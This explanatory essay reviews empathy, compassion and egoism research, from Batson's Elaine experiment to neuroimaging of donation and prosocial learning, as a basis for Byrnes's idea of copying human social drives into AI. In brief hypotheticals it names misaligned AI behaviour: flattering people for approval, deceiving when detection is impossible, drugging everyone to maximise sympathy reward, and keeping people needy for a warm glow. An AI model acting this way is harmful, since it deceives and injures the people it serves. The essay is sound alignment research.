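# Empathy and social instincts as a source of concern for others, and whether an AI that copied them would care about people

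## What are empathy and the social instincts, and why copy them into an AI?

Empathy is sharing or registering what another being feels. Psychologists usually study it alongside compassion, a feeling for someone in need that includes a wish for their welfare. Both are social instincts, as are the wish for approval and the pleasure people get from a rival's bad luck. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about these instincts. AI safety researchers joined in more recently, because some of them think an AI with a few of the same instincts might care what happens to people.

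Whether that is a sensible hope depends a good deal on which instincts they mean, and here the vocabulary gets in the way.

### A colleague in pain

Suppose Peter has slipped a disc and come to work anyway. He sits at his desk, grey in the face, and shifts in his chair every minute or so. Anna, at the next desk, looks up.

She may work out that he is in pain and that, because he has a deadline, he will say he is fine if she asks. This is cognitive empathy, knowing what another person feels or thinks. *…And justice for all* (2026), a study of what moves people to protect the environment, points out in its definitions that cognitive empathy does not require sharing the feeling. It does not require caring about the person either, since a good con man has plenty of it.

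She may also wince and feel something of what he feels, which is called affective empathy. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025), the neuroscientist Tania Singer repeats a definition she developed earlier with Frédérique de Vignemont. It has four parts: Anna is in an emotional state, the state resembles Peter's, she got into it by observing or imagining his, and she knows that he is its source. Without the last part, this is emotional contagion, in which Anna grows tense over the morning without realizing that her tension came from the person at the next desk.

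One possibility is that Anna finds Peter's suffering hard to bear and wants her own discomfort to stop. Psychologists call this personal distress, or empathic distress. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023), a trial of app-based training, links it to a wish to withdraw. Anna can relieve her distress by fetching Peter a painkiller or, just as well, by leaving him and taking her laptop to the canteen.

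Or she may feel compassion, which the same trial describes as feeling *for* a person, whereas empathy is feeling *with* them. Then the canteen is no use to her, because she wants Peter to be better. *Physical attractiveness and sex as modulatory factors of empathic brain responses* (2015) summarises earlier research in which people who felt compassion helped more often than people who felt distress.

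Not all researchers divide these concepts this way. Singer concedes that no single definition of empathy exists. *What is Sympathy?*, a paper on emotions directed at others, distinguishes affective empathy, contagion, perspective-taking, personal distress and sympathy, using "sympathy" for roughly what is called "compassion" above. *Empathy and psychopathology in children and adolescents* (2024) counts concern for others as part of affective empathy, and sympathy as a subset of empathy. So two studies can both report on "affective empathy" even though only one measured anything like a wish for Peter to feel better.

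The kind of empathy matters when building an AI. An AI with excellent cognitive empathy but no other kind would know exactly how Peter feels and have no reason to mind. Personal distress would give it a reason, but it might relieve that distress by turning its camera away from Peter instead of helping him.

An office rival notices Peter's pain as fast as Anna does and is pleased. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Steven Byrnes argues that a quick, involuntary registering of other people's feelings underlies envy and schadenfreude as well as kindness. Byrnes works on the safety of a hypothetical AI modelled on the brain, and he has written the fullest case for copying human social drives. He calls the slower kind of empathy, in which the observer's feelings come to match the other person's, "inevitably prosocial". That seems too strong, because in the same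 passage he allows that the observer may shut the sufferer out, as Anna does in the canteen and as happens in compassion fatigue.

### Rewards, drives and desires

Byrnes draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, to explain what it would take to put empathy and social instincts into a machine. Such a system has a reward function, which marks outcomes as good or bad and so shapes what the system learns to pursue. In his account, people have one too. It consists of innate drives, which are inborn circuits that produce reward, such as the one that makes eating pleasant when we are hungry. Desires are learned from these rewards. A hungry person who eats dumplings from a particular shop a few times will later cross town for those dumplings.

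Social instincts work the same way. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, a post from his 2022 series, Byrnes warns against confusing an innate drive towards altruism with the dictionary concept of altruism. The drive is circuitry deep in the brain that helps explain why people sometimes find helping rewarding. Anna's wish for Peter's operation to go well is a desire, and no gene could have specified Peter or operations. But she could have learned that desire from a drive that gave her a little reward whenever a friend seemed better and a little punishment whenever a friend seemed worse.

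Byrnes has since proposed a brain circuit for this and named two kinds of reward it produces. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he defines Sympathy Reward as the reward a person gets when someone they regard as a friend seems happy, and the punishment they get when that friend seems to suffer. Approval Reward is the reward they get when someone who matters to them seems pleased with them, and the punishment when that person seems displeased. Both reverse towards an enemy. Sympathy Reward becomes pleasure in the enemy's suffering, and Approval Reward becomes enjoyment of picking fights.

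Some informal observations suggest that the wish for approval is a drive, and not just a strategy people learn because it is useful. In his post on social instincts, Byrnes writes that he would be far happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to hear it of some obscure bureaucrat, even one better placed to help his career. He adds that small children crave admiration when it gets them nothing, and that some psychopaths seem to lack the craving. These observations aren't experiments, but they count against the idea that people merely calculate what approval will bring them. Still, a habit formed early in life might feel much the same as a drive.

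Byrnes has in mind a "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that can do the full range of things people do with their minds and learns by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. One part learns to predict the world, another proposes plans, and a third estimates how good each plan is and corrects its estimates when reward arrives. The programmers write the reward function in the source code and can make it whatever they like, but they cannot sensibly leave it empty. Byrnes points out that if the reward function of MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, always returned zero, the program would make random moves forever and would not develop a concern for justice.

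This kind of system differs from today's chatbots, which get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and Byrnes does not claim that lessons about one apply to the other.

The programmers' aim is alignment. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Jacob Cannell, an engineer and blogger, offers a more demanding definition in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), where one agent is aligned with others to the degree that it pushes the world in the direction they would push it themselves if they could. An AI can meet the first definition without meeting the second. People may prefer an AI that flatters them, and an AI guided by their approval will learn to do so, even though flattery doesn't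 help them achieve their goals. Being aligned with human *interests* therefore means acting for people's good and not merely pleasing them.

### The argument for copying

Byrnes's notes of 2026 state the argument in a few lines. Slightly rearranged, it goes like this:

1. Either people are capable of acting in ways that lead to a good future, or they are not.
2. If they are not, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.
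3. If they are, then a sufficiently human-like AI is probably capable of it too.

People are capable of it, when they are, partly because of motives such as compassion and helpfulness, which grow out of the human reward function. In a brain-like AGI, programmers write the reward function, and Byrnes regards choosing it as by far their most important opportunity to intervene. So they should find out how the human reward function works and use it as a starting point.

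The usual alternative is to decide what the AI should want (to obey instructions, say, or to design a better solar cell without causing a disaster) and then find a way to make it want that. *Two paths forward* calls this route "controlled AGI" and calls copying the social instincts "social-instinct AGI". Designers of a social-instinct AGI don't need to know its particular goals. They rely on knowing the process that produced those goals, much as Anna's friends trust her without a list of everything she wants. Byrnes is somewhat more hopeful about this route, partly because decent people exist in nature and controlled AGIs don't, but he recommends work on both.

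The argument shows that a good outcome is possible if an AI's mind is sufficiently like ours, so its conclusion depends mostly on what counts as "sufficiently". Byrnes writes that if an AI lay inside the range of human variation in every respect, we could simply look at how people behave and expect the same of it. But an AI will fall outside that range in some respects. It will probably have no human body and no childhood in a human community, it may have ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain can hold, and neuroscientists will have worked out only some of the circuits. That leaves a harder kind of argument, which would have to explain how particular drives and experiences combine to produce moral motives, and nobody has written the textbook on that yet.

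Good parenting won't make up for missing social instincts, because experience helps only if the learner already has the drives that respond to it. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and in some cases someone lost limbs. Byrnes gives the extreme example of a rock, which wouldn't learn to care about people however lovingly someone raised it.

*Alignment is social* (2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others as the fundamental alignment problem of human societies. If societies do much to solve that problem, the decent behaviour that the argument starts from comes partly from norms and institutions, and an AI could inherit the human drives without them.

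### Where the idea came from

Others made the proposal before Byrnes. *Two paths forward* credits a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, who wanted to reverse-engineer human social instincts, install them in an AI, and then raise it in a loving family. Cannell was blogging about neuroscience and AI safety even earlier, between 2010 and 2015. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes recalls reading Cannell when Byrnes was new to the subject. Byrnes's own series appeared in early 2022, and several related proposals followed within the year.

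Cannell's version relies nearly entirely on altruism, empathy and love. He thinks most of what drives people, including ambition and the pursuit of status, is a general urge towards empowerment, which he defines as maximising the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes. Roughly, an empowered agent's choices make a large difference to what happens next. This urge is useful for learning but dangerous on its own. Evolution tempered it by linking people's motives to the welfare of others, and Cannell wants AI developers to do the same by letting the agent learn selfishly at first, then connecting its model of what others want to its own goals as it matures. He would test the result in simulated worlds, including one where the winner must choose between permanent power and giving up its own life to revive everyone else.

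The disagreement with Byrnes affects what an AI could copy. If the wish for status is just part of the drive for empowerment, there is no separate approval drive to copy, and the AI's concern for people would have to come from sympathy alone.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed an approach called shard theory, argued more generally in 2022 that humans are the best evidence available about how a learning system comes to care about anything. They reasoned that some people care deeply about animals that could never repay them, so some mechanism must produce this caring, and researchers ought to find it. Critics replied that empathy evolved under pressures that no AI will face. The answer is that aircraft can fly even though they never faced the pressures that shaped wings. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that a mechanism's origin does not matter, and someone still has to find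 the mechanism. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022) similarly urged researchers to work out why we trust some people instead of treating the matter as a black box.

Geoffrey Hinton's call for AI with maternal instincts has since helped the idea reach a wider public. Byrnes has become more specific about what to leave out. In the 2026 notes, he writes that we should not be "slavishly copying human social instincts into AGIs", since nobody wants an AI with teenage angst or bloodlust. He would drop both hostile rewards. He believes the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separate enough for programmers to strengthen one and weaken the other, although *Two paths forward* predicts side-effects and says that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. He thinks the scenario he plans for, in which a powerful and callous brain-like AGI already exists and rival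 groups are close behind, would probably end in human extinction.

### What a copied drive would have to do

To select and edit drives, programmers need a standard. A drive worth copying has to meet four conditions.

1. It aims at the other person's welfare. Personal distress fails here, because it aims at the observer's own relief, and so does a wish for approval that a convincing show of helpfulness would satisfy.

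2. It responds to people, although its owner is not one. Byrnes suspects that human sympathy relies on inborn detectors for members of our own species, which react to faces, gaits, voices and soft touch. They work reliably for family members and not at all for bacteria. An AI needs something that puts humans on the right side of that line, without spending its efforts on the happiness of teddy bears.

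3. It stays on when concern is costly and nobody can punish its absence. People often shut out a sufferer when that feels better than empathising. Byrnes also reports that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught. He goes back and forth over whether this fear is what keeps him honest, and it matters which, because a vastly more capable AI could form plans in which getting caught was out of the question.

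4. Acting on it does people good. An AI could care sincerely about how people feel and still do something dreadful. Byrnes expects that Sympathy Reward by itself, in a sufficiently powerful AI, would lead it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips.

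## Is human concern for others real, or self-interest in disguise?

Compassion by definition includes a wish for the other person's welfare, so it seems to meet the first of these conditions easily. But people may not really have such a wish. Anna may think she wants Peter to get better when she only wants to stop feeling bad about him, or to seem kind to the rest of the office. If all human kindness is like that, there is no concern for others to copy, and an AI modeled on humans would help people only while helping was the easiest way to get something for itself.

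Psychological egoism is the view that human concern for others is self-interest in disguise. Thomas Hobbes held it. In *Brief Lives*, John Aubrey describes Hobbes giving alms to a beggar. When someone asked why, Hobbes replied that the gift relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it.

Egoists accept that people help each other, and even that they want to. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the disagreement is about ultimate desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Suppose Anna wants to go to the pharmacy because she wants a painkiller, and she wants a painkiller because she wants Peter's back to stop hurting. A defender of altruism thinks her desire for Peter's relief can be ultimate, at least sometimes. An egoist thinks she always wants it because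 of something she ultimately wants for herself.

A single desire that wasn't self-interested would refute egoism, even if it wasn't altruistic either. Joseph Butler pointed out in the eighteenth century that someone bent on revenge wants another person to suffer, a desire that aims at neither his own benefit nor the other person's.

We can't settle the matter by asking people why they help, because they may not know. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, spent decades looking for a better method. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that compassion, which he calls "empathy" or "empathic concern", makes people want the other person's welfare for its own sake. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, contrast this with psychologists' long-standing assumption that people help others ultimately to benefit themselves.

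Batson looked for situations in which concern for others and self-interest would lead to different behaviour. Someone who only wants their own discomfort to stop can leave instead of helping, so he gave people a way to leave.

### The Elaine experiment

In 1981, Batson, Duncan and colleagues had female students watch another student, Elaine, try to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students believed they were watching her live over closed-circuit television, but it was a recording and Elaine was acting. After the second trial, Elaine told Martha, the assistant giving the shocks, that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. Martha wondered aloud whether the student watching might take Elaine's place.

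The experimenters varied two things. They told some participants that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, and told others that they could leave. They also showed each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were either very different from those the participant had given some weeks earlier or closely matched them. Earlier research suggested that people feel more for those who resemble them, so the experimenters meant the matching questionnaire to produce more compassion.

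These were the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was different (low compassion) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was similar (high compassion) | 91% | 82% |

Three of the four cells do little to distinguish the theories. Both predict that people who feel little compassion will mostly leave if they can, and that more of them will help if the alternative is to sit through eight more trials. Both also predict that people who feel a lot of compassion will often help when they can't leave.

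The theories make different predictions about people who feel a lot of compassion and are free to leave. If compassion is just an unpleasant feeling that people want to end, they should leave, since that is less painful than taking electric shocks. If they want Elaine's suffering to stop, they have a reason to stay, because leaving wouldn't stop it. In this group, 91% stayed and volunteered to take the shocks.

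This is an impressive result from a very small experiment. Each group had eleven women, so 91% means ten of them, and the apparent rise from 82% to 91% reflects a difference of one person. But Batson and his associates ran several more experiments, varying the person in need and the way they made escape easy, and mostly found the same pattern. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, an overview by researchers on Batson's side of the debate, more than half a dozen studies have used this logic.

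In one of the exceptions, a 1983 study, Batson's group told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Even those who reported a lot of compassion tended to leave when they could. Batson's explanation was that they still wanted to help but wanted to avoid the pain more. That is plausible, but it makes his hypothesis harder to refute, since he can explain any failure to help in the same way. If he is right, concern can be sincere and still give way to the prospect of pain that would do no harm. That makes it harder to meet the third condition, that concern should survive when helping requires a sacrifice.

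An egoist could also reply that the women who felt for Elaine in the original experiment may have expected to keep thinking about her after they left, so leaving would not have ended their discomfort. Doris and colleagues ask whether you would expect to feel fine after abandoning your own mother in grave distress. Stocks and colleagues tested this reply in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the person out of their minds. Compassion was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget the person easily.

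### Sadness, shame and oneness

Egoists have also proposed other selfish motives for helping. Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued in 1987 that people who feel compassion also feel sad, and help to cheer themselves up. In their experiments, participants who felt compassion no longer gave extra help if they had just received praise or money, or if they believed a pill would keep their mood from changing for a while. In 1989 Batson's group told participants that something else was about to cheer them up. On Cialdini's account, these participants had no need to help, but those who felt compassion still helped just as much.

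The two sides never fully agreed about sadness, but Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) later conceded in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* that Batson's position appeared to have "won the war in important respects".

Another suggestion is that people help because they fear what others will think of them if they don't, and expect harsher judgement when the person in need arouses compassion. Fultz and colleagues (1986) tested this with a lonely student called Janet. Participants read notes in which Janet said that she was new to the state and hoping to find a friend. Some were told to imagine how she felt, and others to be objective and attend to her writing technique. They then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her.

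Half the participants believed that the experimenter would know their decision and that Janet would find out if they refused. The other half replied in a sealed envelope and read in a letter that if they declined, Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. Anyone in this group who would help only to avoid looking bad could safely refuse. But participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who hadn't in both conditions.

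Doris and colleagues point out that sealed envelopes don't hide anything from God. Many people believe that God sees what they do and punishes unkindness. If they expect him to be especially displeased when they ignore someone they feel for, an egoist would predict the 1986 results. Batson's case rests on eliminating selfish explanations, and neither he nor his colleagues have eliminated this one. An experiment about avoiding disapproval also doesn't show how much people want approval for its own sake, a separate question for later.

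Cialdini's last and more radical suggestion was that when we feel for someone, we may see them as part of ourselves, so that helping them is not selfless. In the first of three studies, Cialdini and colleagues asked 90 students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose whether to do nothing, give the person an apartment guide, spend a few hours driving around looking for a new place, or have the person to stay. They also picked one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and said how readily they would use the word "we" about it. The researchers combined the circle and "we" ratings into a measure of "oneness". Across the three studies, compassion no longer predicted help once they took oneness into account.

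The circles don't show that Anna's kindness to Peter is self-interested, as Cialdini needs them to. A woman of thirty who saves for her own old age is being prudent rather than generous, because she and the old woman are the same person. For Anna's kindness to be self-interested in this way, she would have to think she *is* Peter. Nobody thinks that after choosing a pair of circles, and Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that people who feel at one do not confuse their bodies or their situations. Anna may feel very close to Peter and still want to stop a pain that she knows is in his back.

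Another problem with the first study is that the eviction was imaginary, so participants could promise someone their sofa without having to give it up. Batson's group published a reply the same year, criticising the study's methods and reporting two of their own experiments in which compassion again led to helping.

Cialdini and colleagues have a better objection to Batson's experiments, which tested egoistic motives one at a time, each in a different situation. People might help to relieve sadness in one experiment and to avoid guilt in another. Ruling out guilt in the first and sadness in the second would then not rule out egoism. A fair test would rule out several motives at once.

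### Have the findings held up?

Most of these experiments were small, and psychologists have since become wary of small experiments. Three claims are worth separating: that people who feel compassion help more, that *making* people feel compassion leads them to help more, and that they help for the other person's sake.

There is good evidence that empathy is linked to helping. In 1987 Eisenberg and Miller combined many studies and found the link for most measures of empathy, though not when researchers had assessed empathy from reactions to pictures and stories. Doris and colleagues also cite a preregistered online study of 680 people by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) that clearly supported the link.

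The evidence for the second claim is weaker. *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) repeated the Janet experiment with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance. Participants volunteered just as much when their decision was private, as Batson would expect. But those who had imagined Janet's feelings did not volunteer significantly more than those who had been objective, so the study found no clear increase in helping for altruism or egoism to explain.

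Other attempts to make people more generous by inducing empathy have also failed. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, participants divided real money between themselves and someone who had no say in the split, and a standard perspective-taking exercise did not make them give more. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports three experiments with 1,188 people in which manipulating empathy did not affect how well participants learned to benefit people in need.

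Real compassion could still have effects despite these failures. A paragraph of instructions may be a weak way to change what somebody feels, and neither of the last two experiments gave people the choice that Elaine's observers had. But the failures weaken Batson's case, because so much of it relies on such instructions. The Elaine experiment used similarity instead, so this problem doesn't apply to it, but it had only eleven people in each condition. A large preregistered version of it, with the option to leave, would be more informative than any of these experiments.

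Even if the early results are sound, they don't prove that people are altruistic, because helping can have other motives. Doris and colleagues point out that someone might help because she wants to uphold a moral principle or do what people in her society do, and that neither desire is egoistic or altruistic. She might also help out of habit, with no ultimate desire behind it. This matters for copying human kindness, because an AI that acquired just our desire to follow local norms would be only as kind as those norms.

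Toddlers provide some evidence here because they have little grasp of social norms. Felix Warneken and his collaborators found that eighteen-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy to do it. They help without a reward, and some evidence suggests that rewarding them makes them less keen to help. They might want approval, or be repeating something that earned praise before, and nobody has tested these possibilities in toddlers as carefully as Batson tested them in students. But children seem to start carefully managing their reputations only later in childhood.

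The simplest egoist explanation, that people help to stop feeling bad, now seems unlikely to account for all helping. Genuine concern for others fits the evidence better, though Batson has not proved that it motivates people to help.

### Why the drive evolved and what it aims at

Some people think biology showed long ago that kindness is ultimately selfish, because natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed."

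Biologists do have good explanations of how helping can evolve. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread even if it costs the helper offspring, because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene. The condition is

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8.

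Suppose that a woman who shares food with her brother in a famine has one fewer child than she otherwise would, and he has three more. Then *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours sharing. If she shares with her cousin instead, *rb* is only 3/8, and selection works against it. The cousin would have to have more than eight extra children for selection to favour sharing.

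Hamilton's rule doesn't explain kindness to unrelated friends. In 1971 Robert Trivers offered an explanation called reciprocal altruism, in which helping can benefit the helper if the other party is likely to return the favour. University of Minnesota Libraries' *Understanding Altruism* gives the example of bats, which regurgitate food for a companion that has had a bad night. If giving a meal lowers a well-fed bat's fitness by one unit and raises a hungry bat's by five, the giver gains on average whenever its chance of being fed in return when hungry is better than one in five. Cheats who take and never give can exploit this arrangement, and Trivers thought that human gratitude, sympathy and guilt evolved partly to regulate such exchanges.

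Neither explanation describes what the helper wants. The woman in Hamilton's example doesn't need to know about genes or calculate relatedness. She needs to feed her brother, and one way natural selection can bring that about is by making her care whether he starves. Similarly, hungry people want food rather than descendants, and people who use contraception want sex while deliberately preventing the reproduction for which that desire evolved.

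Biologists and philosophers use "altruism" for different things. Doris and colleagues borrow an example from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. A parent who wants her child to flourish, for the child's sake, is an altruist in the philosopher's sense. She is usually not one in the biologist's sense, because helping a child who carries her genes increases her own fitness. Her concern may well make her a better parent, because a parent who only wanted relief from the sound of crying could walk out of earshot.

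Cialdini and colleagues blur this distinction when they use Hamilton to support their argument about oneness. They reason that helping a relative can be selfish because the relative shares our genes, and so contains part of what we count as the self. That might be a reasonable way to talk about genes, but it doesn't show whether a sister has a selfish motive.

On Byrnes's account, Anna learned to want Peter to recover because she was rewarded when friends seemed better. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose view Doris and colleagues describe, think a desire learned this way has a "taint" of egoism, since Anna has it only because having it benefited her. They still count it as altruism, of a kind they call "non-classical". This seems right, because only Peter's recovery would satisfy the desire, however Anna came to have it. The desire's history could still matter, because a change in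 the rewards might remove a desire that rewards created.

An AI that copied our social instincts would inherit the content of the drive but not its evolutionary function. Programmers would copy the circuit that makes a friend's happiness rewarding, but not Hamilton's rule, and an AI with no genes or cousins would have no reason to stop caring about people because they aren't its kin. But the circuit's triggers would be copied too. Cialdini and colleagues list kinship, friendship, similarity and familiarity as the cues that go with compassion. If a copy relied on the same cues, its concern for us would depend on whether we seemed similar or familiar to it.

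## How does the brain turn another person's feelings into a motive?

If Anna learned to want Peter's recovery because she felt rewarded when he improved, then her brain must treat an improvement in Peter's back as a reward. It isn't obvious how it could. Her brain detects sugar through nerves that evolved for that purpose, but it has no nerves connected to Peter's back, so she has to judge how he feels from signs such as a grey face and shifting in his chair.

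Most of the human evidence on this comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks the flow of oxygen-rich blood to more active parts of the brain, which gives a slow and somewhat blurred picture of where activity rises.

### Watching a partner get a shock

The best-known result comes from *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), by Tania Singer and her colleagues. Sixteen couples took part, according to HealthDay. The woman lay in a brain scanner while her partner sat next to it. Each had an electrode on the right hand that could deliver a painful or painless pulse, and a signal showed her when he was getting a painful one.

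Her own pain activated a wide network of regions, and her partner's pain activated part of it. The shared part included the anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden behind the temple, and the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Women with higher empathy scores showed more activity in both regions. Other regions responded only to the woman's own pain, including the sensorimotor cortex, which helps register where on the body something hurts. Singer's group concluded that the women shared the unpleasantness of the pain but not the sensation in the hand.

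Later research supports the claim about shared unpleasantness. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, a meta-analysis, found consistent activity in the anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate across 1,112 participants who had observed other people's pain. The evidence gives less support to the claim about sensation. Another meta-analysis, *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, found that other people's pain also activates a strip of cortex that processes touch. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* also found activity in sensory areas, and a placebo reduced it in one of them. Perhaps people share more of the sensation when they see a needle go into a hand than when they see a signal that someone is in pain.

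The more serious gap in explaining Anna's motives is that sharing an unpleasant feeling does not necessarily make a person want to do anything about it. The women in the scanner had to lie still, so the experiment could not show whether they would have helped. The same activity in the insula might come before Anna fetches Peter a painkiller or before she retreats to the canteen. In later scans, this activity was weaker when the sufferer belonged to an out-group.

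### Mirror neurons

A popular explanation of Singer's result involves mirror neurons. In the 1990s, researchers in Italy recorded from single brain cells in monkeys and found some that fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it saw someone else grasp one. Writers soon extended the idea from movements to feelings. *A hypothetical neurological association between dehumanization and human rights abuses*, for example, describes Singer's experiment as groundbreaking early evidence that people understand another person's pain by simulating it internally.

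Singer's experiment can't show that the same cells respond to Anna's pain and Peter's, because each point in an fMRI image averages over a huge number of cells. Each person's pain could activate different cells that happen to be neighbours. The women were also responding to a signal whose meaning they had to know. They didn't need to see a flinch or a grimace, so there was no movement to mirror.

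People who have never felt pain are a further difficulty for the idea that we empathize by replaying our own pain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* describes patients who are insensitive to pain from birth and yet feel distress at pictures of injured bodies. They may instead work out that the injury is bad from what they know about injuries. This suggests that compassion doesn't require having felt pain, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build it into a machine without a body.

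Some brain cells probably mirror pain. In 2019, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and their colleagues reported cells in the rat cingulate that fired both when a laser hurt the rat and when the rat watched another receive a shock. But mirroring alone would not explain a motive to help. If cells in Anna's brain copy Peter's pain, she can recognize that he is hurting, but a rival who enjoys Peter's pain has to recognize it too.

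### Giving money away

The brain's reward system is a better place to look for a motive. In *Human Fronto-Mesolimbic Networks Guide Decisions about Charitable Donation*, Moll, Krueger and colleagues (2006) offered 19 people $128 each and scanned them while they made anonymous decisions about real charities. In some trials, participants could take money. In others, they could give a charity $5, either at no cost or by losing $2 of their own.

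On average, participants sacrificed $51, or 40% of the money. This figure overstates their generosity because it includes money they gave up to stop charities from getting any. The causes included abortion, the death penalty and nuclear power, and a participant who disliked a charity could turn down $2 for herself to deny it $5.

Receiving money and choosing to donate both activated the ventral tegmental area and the striatum, deep structures that also respond to food, sex and drugs. Only donating activated the subgenual area, which lies low on the inner side of the frontal lobes. Moll and colleagues link this area to attachment because earlier studies had found activity there when people looked at their own babies and romantic partners. Participants who more often made costly donations had more activity in and around the lower part of the striatum. The correlation was 0.58, but with only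 19 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

These donors may have enjoyed giving more than they enjoyed the charity's gain. Economists call the pleasure of giving "warm glow" and contrast it with "pure altruism", which is satisfaction at a good outcome no matter who brought it about. Someone who wants only the warm glow has no reason to be pleased if a stranger feeds the hungry first.

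*Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations* (Harbaugh, 2007) reports a way to separate the two. Harbaugh's team gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them during transfers to a local food bank. Half the transfers were voluntary. The rest were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could only press a button to acknowledge them. The team told the women that the experimenters would not know their choices.

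A woman couldn't take credit for money the food bank gained in the compulsory trials, which worked like a tax. Her striatum still responded to those gains, in much the same places as when she gained money herself. The team then used the compulsory trials to predict behaviour in the voluntary ones. The ten women who had responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own accepted 58% of the voluntary transfers that cost them money, while the other nine accepted 31%.

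There was also evidence of warm glow. The striatum responded more to voluntary transfers than to compulsory ones, and the women reported about 10% more satisfaction when transfers were voluntary. This was partly because they could refuse, which they did in 55% of the cases that would have cost them money. But the difference remained after the researchers accounted for the money the women saved by refusing.

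We can't tell from the scans whether these women wanted hungry people to have food or wanted only the pleasure they felt when the food bank gained. People are usually pleased when they get what they want, so the women's pleasure fits a real wish to see hungry people fed, and it doesn't prove the egoist's view that people give in order to enjoy the reward. But the scans do make it likely that a benefit to a stranger can act as a reward, even when the person who feels the reward did nothing to bring the benefit about.

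If programmers copied warm glow but not the other reward, their AI would want to be the one who helps, so it would have a reason to keep people in need.

### Learning for someone else

A reward should do more than light up a scan. In reinforcement learning, it should change what the learner does next, by way of a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the learner expected. The simplest rule is

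new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward − old estimate)

where *α*, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Anna expects a button to pay 50 points and it pays 100. If her learning rate is 0.2, her estimate rises to 60, and if it is 0.1, only to 55.

Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, tested whether people learn this way when someone else gets the reward. Participants did, though more slowly than when they earned money for themselves. Scans showed that activity in the subgenual cingulate followed prediction errors when participants played for another person, but not when they played for themselves or for nobody. Moll's group had found roughly the same region active in donors.

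In another researcher's study, participants learned to prevent harm rather than win money, and they did at least as well for another person as for themselves.

A scan can show that the subgenual cingulate is active during this kind of learning, but not whether the learning depends on it. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) compared 28 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the larger region that contains the subgenual cingulate, with 21 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people.

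The participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which gave 100 points 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Depending on the block, the points became money for the participant, became money for another player, or were worth nothing. The participant had seen only the other player's gloved hand, waving from behind a door. The experimenters said this player didn't know about the extra money, so the participant had no reason to expect gratitude.

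Compared with both control groups, patients with ventromedial damage chose less accurately for the other player than for nobody. Those with damage to the subgenual cingulate, or to a nearby part of the cingulate, had particular trouble learning for someone else. This is the best evidence so far that part of the human brain is necessary for treating another person's gains as rewards. But the damage also had nonsocial effects. People usually do better when playing for themselves than when the points are worthless, and these patients did not.

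The three groups didn't differ significantly in how empathetic they said they were. Perhaps people can still feel for others and describe themselves as caring when the link from those feelings to what they learn is damaged. Or the questionnaire may have been too crude to reveal a difference, or 28 patients may have been too few.

The learning rate is also a poor measure of kindness. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* found that young people with more cognitive empathy performed better for others but had lower learning rates. A lower rate can help when one symbol is reliably better, because a person who overreacts to each result will keep abandoning that symbol after a bit of bad luck.

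### Training empathy and training compassion

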